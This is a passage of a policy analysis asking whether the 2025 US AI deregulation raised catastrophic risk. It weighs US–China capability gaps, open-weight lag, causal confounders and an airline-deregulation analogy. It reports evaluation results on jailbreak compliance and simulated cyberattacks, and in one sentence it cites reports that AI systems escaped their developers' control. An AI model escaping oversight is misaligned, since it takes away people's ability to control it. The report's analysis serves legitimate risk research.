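- the lag in months, meaning how long ago an American model first did as well as the best Chinese model does now
- the difference in scores on the same tests
- the difference in computing power available for AI.

Differences in scores often make the gap look small. Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance, report finds* (2026) put it at 2.7% in April. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported Bloomberg Intelligence's June figure of 6%, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. In October, the state newspaper China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported around 3%. But in late November, the best public American model scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and the best Chinese one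 scored 47, or 28% less, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. New American models explain part of the difference, but the index had also recently added tests on which Chinese models do worse.

The measured gap depends on the choice of tests because easy tests hide differences. When CAISI evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, it and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 each solved 96% of the problems from one mathematics contest. On PortBench, a private test of rewriting software in another programming language, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Adding more contest problems to the evaluation would shrink the average difference even if neither model changed.

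A lag in months is easier to interpret, but it depends on what the analyst compares the Chinese model with. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01, describes three options: the frontier model that scores just above the Chinese one, the one that scores just below it, or a smooth line through all the frontier models. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6 on an index of general capability from the research group Epoch AI. It lagged by five months when compared with Gemini 3 Pro, which scored higher, and by eight months when compared with GPT-5, which scored 150. The index's margin of error for Kimi K2.6, about 148 to 159, includes both models' scores.

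The lag is also backward-looking. yaroslavvb (2026) calculated in *How far behind is open-source AI?* that in June 2026 the Chinese model GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. Its index score was 51, while the best closed model had already reached 60. The 3.4-month lag does not show how long Chinese developers would need to reach 60.

Computing power indicates what a country could build next. 80,000 Hours estimates that the US has roughly 16 times as much computing power for AI as China, but that Chinese models are only about six and a half months behind US models. The US advantage in chips has evidently not produced a similarly large lead in models.

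### Chinese models and open-weight models

Most leading Chinese developers let anyone download their models, so many reports use "Chinese" and "open-weight" almost interchangeably. But Alibaba offers Qwen3-Max only through an online service, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Google's Gemma 4 are American open-weight models.

On Epoch AI's general index, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to December 2025, with a range of four to 14 months. On the same index, open-weight models trailed the best models by an average of three months from January 2023 to October 2025, and they have trailed closed models by four months since January 2026. Using the three-month figure as China's lag would underestimate that lag by more than half.

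The two lags also involve different dangers. A closed Chinese model can put pressure on American companies, but its developer can control who uses it. An open-weight model from any country can give a dangerous ability to anyone with enough computing power to run it.

### Results since 2025

CAISI estimates the lag by treating models as students and test tasks as exam questions. In its statistical model, the probability that a model solves a task is

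probability = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

CAISI estimates the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results, then compares the two countries' best models over time. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 on this scale and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Each 400-point increase multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times those of DeepSeek V4 Pro. If DeepSeek's model solved half the tasks at a given difficulty, GPT-5.5 would solve about 93% of them.

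The tests DeepSeek chose suggested a lag of only about two months, compared with eight on CAISI's. CAISI's figure is probably more reliable, because CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results and included private ones that developers could not have trained on. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that public tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. The true difference may be smaller, since private testers often run open models through outside providers, which can make them perform worse.

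CAISI may be biased. When it published its first DeepSeek evaluation in September 2025, Commerce Secretary Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates," according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. But CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) and UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* both found GLM-5.2's cyber abilities similar to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months before GLM-5.2, although UK AISI found a longer lag in simulated attacks on whole networks. The most recent cyber result, from October, is in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

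| Source and period | Models compared | Abilities tested | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023 to 2025 | Chinese and American | General | 7 months on average |
| Epoch AI, January 2023 to October 2025 | Open-weight and best overall | General | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI, since January 2026 | Open-weight and closed | General | 4 months on average |
| UK AISI, January to September 2025 | Open-weight and closed | Cyber | 6 to 10 months |
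| UK AISI, 2026 | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro and closed | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American | Five fields, including cyber | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and American | General and cyber | About 6 months in general, 4 in cyber |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 and closed | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

UK AISI's two rows suggest that the cyber lag shrank between 2025 and 2026. Epoch AI's figure for October is longer, but it comes from a different test, so it does not show that the lag grew again.

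Even when the lag is short, the difference in capability can be large. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Moonshot's July model, Kimi K3, completed an average of 17 steps of a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, while the best American models completed 28.5. Kimi K3 did not gain full control of the target software in any of 41 tasks, while the best models gained it in 20 on average. Still, Kimi K3 finished the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts.

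### Whether a longer lead makes developers safer

Extending Sacks's argument for speed to safety requires four premises: lighter rules make American developers faster, the extra speed lengthens their lead, they use some of the extra time for safety work, and the rivals they stay ahead of are less careful than they are.

It is doubtful that the 2025 deregulation sped up US AI development. The Commerce Department estimated that the planned reporting rule would take the whole industry 5,000 hours a year, which is far too little to change the US lead over China by a month. Companies could have gained more speed from avoiding the stricter rules they expected later, but that effect is hard to measure.

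Anthropic now makes pausing conditional on having a significant lead, which gives some support to the idea that developers would use a lead for safety. But a company can also use the extra months to build a more capable model. An American company's closest competitors are also usually American. In November, nearly all the leading Western developers ranked between the top American and top Chinese models on the Artificial Analysis index, so a longer lead over China would not free OpenAI from pressure to keep up with Anthropic.

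The evidence that Chinese developers are less careful is stronger, at least for safeguards against misuse. In CAISI's 2025 tests, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models.

Abiri argues that the case for speed, which he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", rests on three false assumptions: that a lead lasts, that regulation substantially slows innovation, and that winning the race improves national security on balance.

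Against the first assumption, Abiri points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months. This is a gap in test scores, which can shrink because the tests become too easy. In Epoch AI's data, American models were always at least four months ahead from 2023 to 2025. That lead lasted even though each particular advantage disappeared within months. Abiri's argument is therefore stronger about dangerous abilities, which a lead delays only briefly, than about the lead itself.

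He also argues that clear rules can speed up innovation by reducing uncertainty for companies and investors. But much of the research he cites is about environmental regulation and may not apply to AI.

His security argument is the most relevant to catastrophic risk. He thinks a country racing without oversight gives up the means to stop AI from spreading bioweapon abilities and to keep very advanced systems under control. Other countries then do the same, he argues, and all of them become less safe. This could be true even if the US stayed far ahead, but only if pursuing a lead made developers less careful. The public record on safety staffing and outside testing is not enough to establish whether it did.

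ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* suggests that the United States might not lose its lead by being more cautious, because Chinese developers learn from American models and methods. ChinaTalk estimates that they are six to seven months behind but would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American work. If American companies held each model back for six months of testing, Chinese companies would also have to wait longer to learn from it, so the real gap might hardly change. The estimate is uncertain because nobody has seen Chinese developers work without American models to follow.

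A third argument is that a narrow gap is dangerous. A close Chinese rival may push American developers to release models sooner, and Chinese open-weight models may spread dangerous abilities without effective safeguards. The evidence is stronger for the spread of abilities than for the pressure to release sooner. GLM-5.2 refused most of the openly malicious cyber requests but none of ten tasks that involved developing working attacks on software. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models did.

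### One gap, opposite conclusions

Suppose the American lead grows from six months to nine in 2027. Someone who thinks a lead gives developers time for caution would see this as good news, while someone who agrees with Abiri might conclude that American companies had raced harder and neglected safety to get there. If the lead shrinks to three months instead, the first person would worry about competitive pressure, and the second could say that deregulation had sacrificed safety for nothing.

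Suppose that, on one theory, the lead has a 60% chance of growing if deregulation raised catastrophic risk and a 40% chance if it did not. On the opposite theory, the percentages are reversed. Someone who gives the two theories equal weight would put the chance of growth at 50% whether or not deregulation raised the risk. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so a longer lead should not change this person's opinion about whether it did.

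People who want to use the gap as evidence need to say beforehand which direction would count as bad news and why. They also need to decide which dates to compare, because greater caution can make the lead look shorter. If an American company releases a model in January and a Chinese one matches it in July, the lag is six months. If the American company instead tests its finished model until April before releasing it, and the Chinese one still matches it in July, the measured lag falls to three months even though neither company's abilities have changed.

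### Chips, copying and Chinese decisions

Federal safety policy is only one of many influences on the gap, and probably a small one. An observer could easily misjudge even a policy that affects the gap directly, as the export of Nvidia's H200 chips shows. In December 2025, the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. Lau and colleagues report that by May 11, 2026, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba.

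None of those chips had shipped as of May, and Nvidia later said it had halted H200 shipments to China. A tracker that counted licenses instead of deliveries would have recorded a huge transfer of computing power that had not happened. The approved chips therefore cannot explain why Chinese models did well that spring. If they had arrived, they would probably have helped Chinese developers catch up, the opposite of what the administration wanted from deregulation.

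A Commerce rule that took effect on November 19 also requires licenses when Chinese companies rent large amounts of computing power on advanced American chips abroad. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), which relies on unnamed sources, reports that the rule could delay Z.ai's next flagship model into 2027. Moonshot reportedly expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power.

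American companies are also trying to prevent distillation, which means training a model on a more capable model's answers. Anthropic said in September that it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models to suspected distillation by Chinese developers. Moonshot has denied that distillation explains Kimi K3's performance. Tom's Hardware reports that stronger defenses could widen the gap to about nine months. If this happens in 2027, the chip rule and the defenses will be much more plausible causes than the end of the federal reporting duty in January 2025.

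The gap also depends on Chinese decisions. Luong (2026) argues in *Two Loops* that open release helps Chinese developers stay near the frontier despite their shortage of computing power, because widespread use leads to further improvements. In testimony to Congress, the analyst Kyle Chan described Chinese policymakers as more interested in using AI throughout the economy than in building artificial general intelligence. If he is right, China may not spend heavily to close the last few months of the gap. If Chinese companies stopped publishing their best models' weights, the open-weight lag would probably grow without the companies becoming any less capable.

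### How long a safeguard on a closed model matters

The open-weight lag is more useful for a narrower purpose. It shows roughly how long a safeguard on a closed model can keep an ability out of general circulation, and people can agree more easily on its direction, since a shorter lag gives defenders less time to prepare. If the safeguard arrives after the closed model's release, the protected period is

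protected time = open-weight lag − delay before the safeguard

For example, a developer might add a safeguard to a closed model one month after releasing it. The safeguard would protect the public for four months if an open-weight model matched the closed one five months after that release, but for only two months if the lag were three months. Companies and governments can use this time to repair vulnerable software, but strengthening the safeguard cannot extend it.

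Similar abilities may also become cheaper when they reach open-weight models. UK AISI put the cost of a long simulated network attack at about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, compared with $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, although DeepSeek's model did not get as far.

These cyber results do not show how long a safeguard against biological weapons would matter. UK AISI warns against applying its lag estimate to other abilities. CAISI tested whether GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct. Estimating the lag in biology would require testing what open-weight models can help someone do.

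## Why a change after 2025 need not be an effect of policy

Some of the six indicators changed after January 2025. In the same period, models improved faster than in 2023, companies spent far more, and new laws took effect in Europe and California. Any of these could have changed an indicator even if federal policy had stayed the same.

### The causal effect

The causal effect of the 2025 deregulation is the difference between two probabilities over the same period:

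effect = P1 − P0

P1 is the probability of a catastrophe with the deregulation. P0, the counterfactual, is what that probability would have been if the government had kept its policy of early January 2025. Better data can improve an estimate of P1, but nobody can collect data on P0, because the government did not keep that policy.

It is tempting to use the risk before the change in place of P0. But a comparison of before and after mixes two things:

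change over time = (P1 − P0) + (P0 − risk before)

In the invented example from the opening section, the yearly risk rises by 2 in 1,000, but deregulation causes only half of that rise.

Even if Trump had left Biden's AI order in place, the Commerce Department's draft reporting rule would probably have stalled for a while. Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that new presidents generally pause their predecessors' unfinished work, and that Trump froze pending rules across the government on his first day.

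### A causal diagram

A causal diagram shows which things affect which others, with an arrow from each cause to its effect. A simple one for this question has six boxes: federal policy, capability, competition, safety practice, reporting and catastrophic risk. The main arrows are:

- federal policy → safety practice, because current and expected duties give developers a reason to take precautions
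- federal policy → reporting, because a duty to disclose reveals problems that companies might keep to themselves
- reporting → safety practice, because officials and developers can correct the problems they know about
- safety practice → risk, because precautions prevent some disasters
- capability → risk, because a more capable model can do more damage
- competition → capability and safety practice, because rivals push each other to build faster and perhaps to test less
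- capability → federal policy, because alarming models make officials act.

Changes in reporting can also change an indicator, such as the incident count, without changing the risk. Bommasani and colleagues found "systemic opacity" in key areas of the AI industry, which suggests the problem is large.

A confounder makes a change in an indicator look like an effect of the policy, either because it moves the indicator at the same time as the policy changes or because it affects both the policy and the indicator. Competition, for example, can shorten safety tests under any president.

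### Faster progress since 2024

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines the results of many tests into one score. Epoch AI reports that the best model's score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. The acceleration began nine months before Trump revoked Biden's order. Epoch AI also notes that METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, began to grow about 40% faster in October 2024.

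Progress was nearly twice as fast in 2025 as in 2023, but the scores around January 2025 do not suggest that deregulation was the reason. In Epoch AI's table, the best score was 126.2 on January 20, 2024, 142.7 a year later, when Trump revoked the order, and 155.1 a year after that. It rose by about 16 points in the year before the revocation and 12 in the year after. Each score is uncertain by a few points, so this does not show a slowdown, but there is no sign of a speed-up either.

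Epoch AI links the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The timing does not match exactly, because OpenAI released the first of these models in September 2024, five months after the estimated turning point.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight possible trends on four measures and found strong evidence of acceleration on three. These focus on programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically and developers can easily train models to do better, so the acceleration is more clearly relevant to cyberattacks than to biological weapons. It could explain much of the rise in incidents with AI agents, a rise that critics might otherwise blame on the 2025 deregulation.

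### Competition and money

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model on January 20, 2025, the same day that Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI. R1 scored 139.7 on Epoch AI's index, 3 points below OpenAI's o1, or about two and a half months of progress at the recent pace of 14 points a year. Anyone could download R1, so American developers now had a strong competitor that cost users little.

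Three months later, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests. The company may have done this because the federal reporting duty had ended, or because of pressure from DeepSeek. The duty ended on the same day that DeepSeek released its model, so we can't tell from the timing which one mattered.

Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure nearly quadrupled in the year to mid-2026. When a company grows this fast, safety's share of its budget can fall simply because the company cannot hire safety researchers as quickly as it can rent computers. An observer might mistake that fall for a response to deregulation.

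### Other policy changes

The European Union's duties for developers of general-purpose AI models began to apply in August 2025, and California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. The largest American developers must comply with both. US federal policy loosened over the same period, so developers may have kept up their precautions for reasons unrelated to it.

If the federal withdrawal lowered the share of releases with a full safety report by 10 percentage points, and the European and Californian rules raised it by 10, the share would stay the same. An observer would then wrongly conclude that deregulation had done no harm.

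SB 53 may be partly a reaction to federal deregulation. California was already working on the subject before the presidential election, and its governor had commissioned the report by Bommasani and colleagues in September 2024. But if deregulation made legislators more willing to act, some of the law's benefit is an indirect effect of deregulation and belongs in P1 − P0.

Some federal decisions outside AI policy also affect the risk. Ferren and Nguyen note in *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight* that the government cut its cybersecurity workforce substantially in the year and a half before June 2026. These cuts could make a successful cyberattack more likely even if the 2025 deregulation had no effect.

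### A revocation that companies expected

The 2024 Republican Party platform promised to repeal Biden's executive order on AI, according to *On day one, Trump rescinds Biden executive order on AI*. By December 2, 2024, Axios (2024) was discussing what would come after the order. Developers plan hiring and testing months ahead, so they could have adjusted before the law changed.

Suppose a developer tested each model for ten weeks in mid-2024, then after the November election cut this to eight weeks and made no further change. A comparison of December 2024 with February 2025 would show no change, although the prospect of deregulation had shortened testing by two weeks. An earlier baseline would help, but the comparison would then also include more of the growth in capability and competition. Before November, companies also could not be sure who would win, so they might have adjusted only partly.

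The same thing may now be happening in reverse. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027, and Lau and colleagues report that incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies. If developers improve their safety practices this winter, an observer might credit voluntary restraint when the cause was the prospect of new rules.

### When danger changes policy

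Changes with other causes can look like effects of policy. Causation can also run in reverse, with the danger causing the policy change, as happened repeatedly in 2026.

In April, Anthropic announced that its Mythos model could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* traces the June order to this announcement. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, had suggested licensing AI models the way the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. In *Reading between the lines of Trump's new executive order on AI*, by deBlanc-Knowles, Bansal and colleagues, Raul Brens Jr. of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, said the government took about two months to respond to the announcement.

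The White House Accord followed reports that AI systems had escaped their developers' control, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). In November, months after the Hugging Face break-in, Trump's task force discussed how to get banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks (International Business Times UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'*).

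When a government tightens oversight in response to greater danger, a simple comparison can make the oversight look harmful. Suppose the yearly risk of catastrophe is 2 in 1,000 under loose rules. A new model doubles it to 4 in 1,000, and the government responds with stricter rules that reduce it to 3 in 1,000. Someone who compares the loose period with the strict one will see the risk rise by half, although the stricter rules cut it by a quarter.

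Reverse causation is a much smaller problem for comparisons that use the January 2025 revocation than for those that use the 2026 restoration. Trump had promised the revocation during his campaign, so he was not responding to anything that happened that month.

It is also hard to say how strict policy became in 2026. CSIS doubted that the June order would change how developers dealt with the government, since the five largest testing partners had already signed agreements. Later that month, the White House held back new Anthropic and OpenAI models. *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that executives who had supported Trump's deregulation then called his improvised crackdown worse than anything Biden had proposed. An analyst who judged the strictness of policy only by the text of executive orders would miss this crackdown.

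### Why not to adjust for safety practice

Researchers often adjust for a confounder by comparing cases in which it has the same value. For example, they could remove the influence of capability by comparing equally capable models released before and after January 2025.

Adjusting for safety practice would hide the effect of deregulation, because deregulation would raise the risk mainly by weakening safety practice. Safety practice is therefore a mediator, a step between the cause and its effect.

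Suppose that a model has a 1% chance of causing serious harm if its developer tests it thoroughly and a 3% chance if the tests are rushed, and that deregulation makes rushed tests more common.

| | Old policy | After deregulation |
|---|---|---|
| Share of models tested thoroughly | 80% | 50% |
| Risk for a thoroughly tested model | 1% | 1% |
| Risk for a model with rushed tests | 3% | 3% |
| Average risk | 1.4% | 2.0% |

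Deregulation raises the average risk by 0.6 percentage points. But if researchers compare only models that developers tested equally well, they find the same risk with and without deregulation, 1% at one level of testing and 3% at the other, and conclude that deregulation made no difference.

Adjusting for safety practice would test only whether deregulation affects the risk other than by changing safety practice. Whether to adjust for capability is less clear. If lighter rules helped companies build better models sooner, capability is partly a mediator, and adjusting for it would also remove some of the effect of deregulation. Epoch AI's index shows no acceleration after January 2025, so the effect through capability is probably small.

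### Three views of the 2025 turn

#### It raised the risk

Abiri makes the most developed argument that deregulation is dangerous. He expects advanced models to guide groups with modest resources through making a pathogen more virulent, producing its DNA and spreading it through the air. He argues that deregulation dismantles the remaining barriers (screening of DNA orders, model evaluations and legal liability) just as they become necessary. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, told the Associated Press that independent checks grow weaker when companies police their own models and the government's role in testing is unclear.

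This view does not depend on the size of the duty that Trump removed, because companies also prepare for the rules they expect. Ferren thinks that leading developers will join the voluntary testing of 2026 partly to prevent more invasive regulation later. If he is right, a government that announces its dislike of regulation loses some of its influence even over voluntary behavior. Kate O'Neill, a technology writer, said in American Banker's *Trump ditched Biden's executive order on AI. What changes?* that safety policies companies had announced in connection with Biden's order were "gone." That fits the argument, though a company can continue a practice after deleting the policy from its website, or ignore a policy that it keeps.

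#### It changed little

Before Trump took office, Axios argued that he would inherit few AI rules he could remove, so his repeal might amount to "more of a rebrand."

Biden's AI order set no consequences for companies that failed to comply, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Much of the order's work was also complete by the end of 2024, when, according to Mondaq, federal agencies had reported meeting all their goals under it except a few with deadlines in 2025. Companies also have their own reasons for caution. Alenka Grealish, an analyst at the research firm Celent, told American Banker that banks would continue to vet AI projects strictly because they remain heavily regulated and care about their brands. AI developers face far less regulation than banks, but a disaster would hurt their reputations too.

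This view covers only the duties that existed in January 2025, but the loss of the stricter duties that would have followed may have been more important.

#### It lowered the risk, or was worth the cost

When Trump revoked the order, Bob Gourley, a former technology chief at the Defense Intelligence Agency, wrote that most of AI's problems require "an ability to innovate faster," according to The Washington Times (2025). On this view, better models offer protection if defenders get them first, because defenders can then repair their software before attackers learn how to exploit it.

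There is some evidence that this can work. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 major organizations disclosed about 1,500 serious software vulnerabilities in June 2026, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos. But Ferren points out that finding flaws is often easier than fixing them, and that school districts and water plants struggle to install repairs. The increase also does not show that deregulation helped, because nobody has shown that Mythos would have arrived later under Biden's rules.

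The other half of the argument concerns China. Kit Conklin of the Atlantic Council prefers voluntary testing to licensing because testing lets the government address the worst dangers without "ceding the innovation race to Beijing." Trump postponed the June order on May 21 because he did not want to "get in the way of that lead," according to Binary Breakaway's *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (2026). In September, he accepted, without giving specifics, that AI needs some regulation, but again said he did not want to give up the advantage over China, according to PBS News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026).

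The indicators could in principle contradict the claim that deregulation made a catastrophe less likely. No measurement of risk can refute the separate claim that deregulation was justified even if it made a catastrophe somewhat more likely, because that depends on how much someone values economic growth or military strength.

### What each view predicts

The table shows what we should expect from each indicator if deregulation raised the risk, barely changed it or lowered it. These expectations are relative to what would have happened over the same period under the old policy, not to 2024.

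| Indicator | Raised the risk | Changed little | Lowered the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety staffing and budgets | A smaller share goes to safety | No difference | The share may fall, but more goes to defensive tools |
| Outside testing | Fewer, shorter or less open tests | Much the same tests, by agreement | Voluntary tests that focus on the worst dangers |
| Safeguard lag | Longer | No difference | Shorter, because developers use their lead to prepare |
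| Incidents per unit of use | More | No difference | Fewer serious ones, because defenders repair flaws sooner |
| State laws | Fewer or weaker duties | Most duties survive | Fewer duties, with no loss of safety |
| US–China gap | Little lasting gain | No difference | A longer American lead |

Several observations fit all three views, so they can do little to settle the disagreement. Under any of the views, incidents would probably have become more common in 2026, the government would have tested more models after Mythos, and fast-growing companies would have hired more safety staff.

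The survival of state laws is also weaker evidence for choosing between the views than it seems. Someone who thinks deregulation affected risk mainly by changing what developers expected can accept that California kept its law and still believe risk rose. The US–China gap can test only the claim that deregulation lengthened the American lead.

Safety's share of resources, the safeguard lag and incidents per unit of use are more informative. For example, suppose someone gives a probability of one third to each of three views: that deregulation raised the risk, changed it little or lowered it. They then learn that the safeguard lag has grown for equally dangerous abilities. They think this was 70% likely under the first view, 50% likely under the second, since competition could also have caused it, and 40% likely under the third. Their probabilities for the three views should then move to 44%,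 31% and 25%.

Most of the disagreement would remain because a longer lag than in 2024 is quite likely (50%) even if deregulation changed little. To lower that probability, an observer would need to know how much the lag would have grown under the old policy.

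## Comparisons that could separate policy from other causes

Economists faced a similar problem after the United States deregulated its airlines in 1978. Until then, the federal Civil Aeronautics Board had suppressed price competition and restricted which airlines could enter or leave a route. Critics feared that airlines competing on price would spend less on maintenance and training. Nobody could observe how many crashes there would have been under continued regulation, so researchers looked for comparisons that could help them estimate the number.

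### Whether airline deregulation made flying less safe

In *Fear of Flying?*, the economist Nancy Rose (1991) reviewed the record of large US airlines from 1955 to 1990. Their accident rate per flight was 54% lower in the ten years after deregulation than in the ten years before. Better aircraft would probably have reduced accidents under any policy, so to check for an effect of deregulation, Rose fitted a trend to 1955–1977 and extended it past deregulation in 1978. The actual rates stayed close to the extended trend, so there was little sign that deregulation had slowed the improvement.

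Researchers also examined how deregulation might have caused crashes, including through financial pressure. In *Profitability and Product Quality*, Rose (1990) used data on 35 airlines from 1957 to 1986 and found that airlines tended to have more accidents in the year after a less profitable one. When an airline's operating profit as a share of revenue rose by 7.6 percentage points, its expected accident rate fell by 7.4%. The link seemed strongest at smaller airlines, and she found no clear link at the largest. She did not treat this as an argument for or against deregulation. Such an argument would also have required an estimate of how much deregulation changed profits.

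Deregulation could also have affected safety through maintenance. Kennet (1993), in *Did Deregulation Affect Aircraft Engine Maintenance?*, found that engines ran longer between major overhauls after 1978, and that deregulation was a significant factor. But engines did not shut down in flight more often as a result. Someone who tracked only overhauls might have concluded that flying had become more dangerous. Shorter safety tests at AI developers could mislead in the same way if automation has made them more efficient, as OpenAI says it has.

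Conclusions about airline accident rates changed as more data became available. *Financial Influences on Airline Safety* (Rose, 1987) found weak evidence that the rates were falling faster than the earlier trend. In Rose's 1991 review, rates in the last four years were slightly above that trend. *Aviation Deregulation and Safety in the United States* (Savage, 1999) used data up to 1996 and found that accident rates had been flat since 1980. They were far above a trend fitted to 1960–1978, although a regression like Rose's still showed no break in the trend.

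Much of this depends on the baseline. Accidents per departure fell by only 0.4% a year in the 1950s but by 8.2% a year in the 1970s, so a trend that leaves out the 1950s is steeper and makes the later record look worse. The measure matters too, because deaths per passenger mile kept falling roughly along the old trend until several unusually deadly crashes in the mid-1990s. Savage attributed the plateau in accidents mainly to a lack of new safety technology and thought it a stretch to blame deregulation for that.

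The number of federal safety inspectors per airline fell from 4 in 1978 to 1.5 in 1985 without a visible rise in accidents. Savage thought researchers could "probably never resolve" how close the country had come to such a rise. He also estimated that airline deregulation caused 9 to 12 extra aviation deaths a year but saved 200 to 300 lives by drawing people out of their cars. By those estimates, an analyst who counted only plane crashes would have wrongly concluded that deregulation increased total deaths.

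### What airline researchers had

The average airline in Rose's sample had 1.35 accidents a year but a fatal one only about every six years. Fatal accidents were too rare to study alone, so she relied mainly on total accidents. Her sample was large enough for this, with 726 yearly observations of airlines that together made millions of flights a year. Far less data is available for AI, because there are perhaps half a dozen frontier developers and each makes only a few major releases a year.

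Federal investigators also examined airline accidents and recorded their causes. Researchers could therefore check whether accidents that airlines could prevent had become more common relative to those with other causes, such as weather, and found that they had not. Rose reports that accidents starting with equipment failure fell by 71% between 1970–78 and 1979–85, compared with 54% for all accidents. No federal agency has a comparable duty to investigate AI incidents.

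Airlines also had to report hazards that did not end in an accident, but these data were much worse. Rose warned that careful airlines might report more of their incidents than careless ones. International flights had only 1% to 5% as many reported incidents as comparable domestic flights, probably in part because regulators found it harder to notice missing reports. Comparisons of OpenAI and Anthropic with developers that have disclosed less have the same problem.

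The policies also differed. In 1978 the government deregulated airline fares and routes but kept its safety regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, which grounded the DC-10 fleet the following year after a crash in Chicago. The airline record is therefore better evidence about the effects of competition under safety rules than about the effects of removing them.

### Interrupted time series around January 2025

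Rose's comparison with the old trend is an interrupted time series. The researcher fits a trend to the data before a policy change and looks for a jump or a change of slope afterwards:

indicator = a + b × time + c × after + d × time since the change

"After" is 0 before January 2025 and 1 from then on, and "time since the change" is 0 until that date. b is the trend before the change, c is the jump, and d is the change in slope.

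One suitable indicator is the number of days between a model's release and the publication of its system card, because both dates are public and available for models released before 2025. If this delay clearly jumped after deregulation, or its slope clearly increased, developers would be publishing later than the earlier trend predicted.

The design assumes that the old trend would have continued without the policy change. This is doubtful because DeepSeek released R1 on the day of the revocation, models were improving faster, and companies had expected the revocation for months. The earlier data is also very limited. Rose had 23 years of data from before deregulation, while a quarterly AI series that began in early 2024 would have four points, too few to rule out most trends, and the last would fall partly after the election.

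### Difference-in-differences between developers

A comparison group can help with causes that affect every developer. Difference-in-differences subtracts the change in a group that the policy barely affects from the change in a group that it affects strongly:

estimated effect = change in the more exposed group − change in the less exposed group

The table uses invented figures for the average number of days that outsiders had to test a model before release.

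| Developers | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three more exposed to US federal policy | 40 | 25 | −15 |
| Three less exposed | 30 | 24 | −6 |

The estimate is −15 − (−6), or −9 days. A before-and-after comparison would have counted all 15 lost days as an effect of deregulation, including the 6 that presumably came from something that affected both groups, such as competition.

This comparison works only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the policy. The more exposed group would be American companies whose training runs were large enough to fall under Biden's reporting requirement. The less exposed group would have to include companies such as France's Mistral or China's DeepSeek, which have fewer resources, less capable models and different governments. When American models become dangerous first, American developers have a reason to change their testing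 first, regardless of US policy.

The design also assumes that the policy does not affect the comparison group indirectly. This is unlikely, because several developers already measure their risk against competitors' models, which makes some imitation almost certain. If deregulation caused the entire 15-day cut at the exposed companies, and the others cut 6 days only because they copied them, the calculation would still give an effect of 9 days instead of 15. If the others had copied the whole cut, it would give zero.

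A comparison inside each company would avoid some of these problems. In June 2025, Lutnick included biosecurity but not loss of control in his examples of risks for the federal testing center to evaluate. Researchers could check whether developers then cut their loss-of-control tests relative to their biology tests. Rapid growth or a race to release would probably affect both kinds of test. The comparison still assumes that the two would have changed alike without the policy. That is also doubtful, because AI agents became much better at acting on their own, which gave developers a reason to test more for loss of control. This could hide an effect of the policy.

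### How little six developers can prove

Suppose the comparison between companies gave the clearest possible result, with each of the three exposed developers cutting its testing by more than any of the other three. A permutation test shows how often this would happen by chance. It compares the actual grouping with every other way of labeling three of the six developers as exposed:

6! / (3! × 3!) = 20 arrangements

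Only one of the 20 puts the three largest cuts in the exposed group. The one-sided p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if exposure made no difference, is therefore 1/20, or 0.05. It could not be lower even if the exposed developers stopped testing altogether. A two-sided test, which also allows for an effect in the other direction, cannot give a p-value below 0.10. If one of the less exposed developers cut slightly more than one of the exposed ones, a one-sided test based on ranks would also give 0.10.

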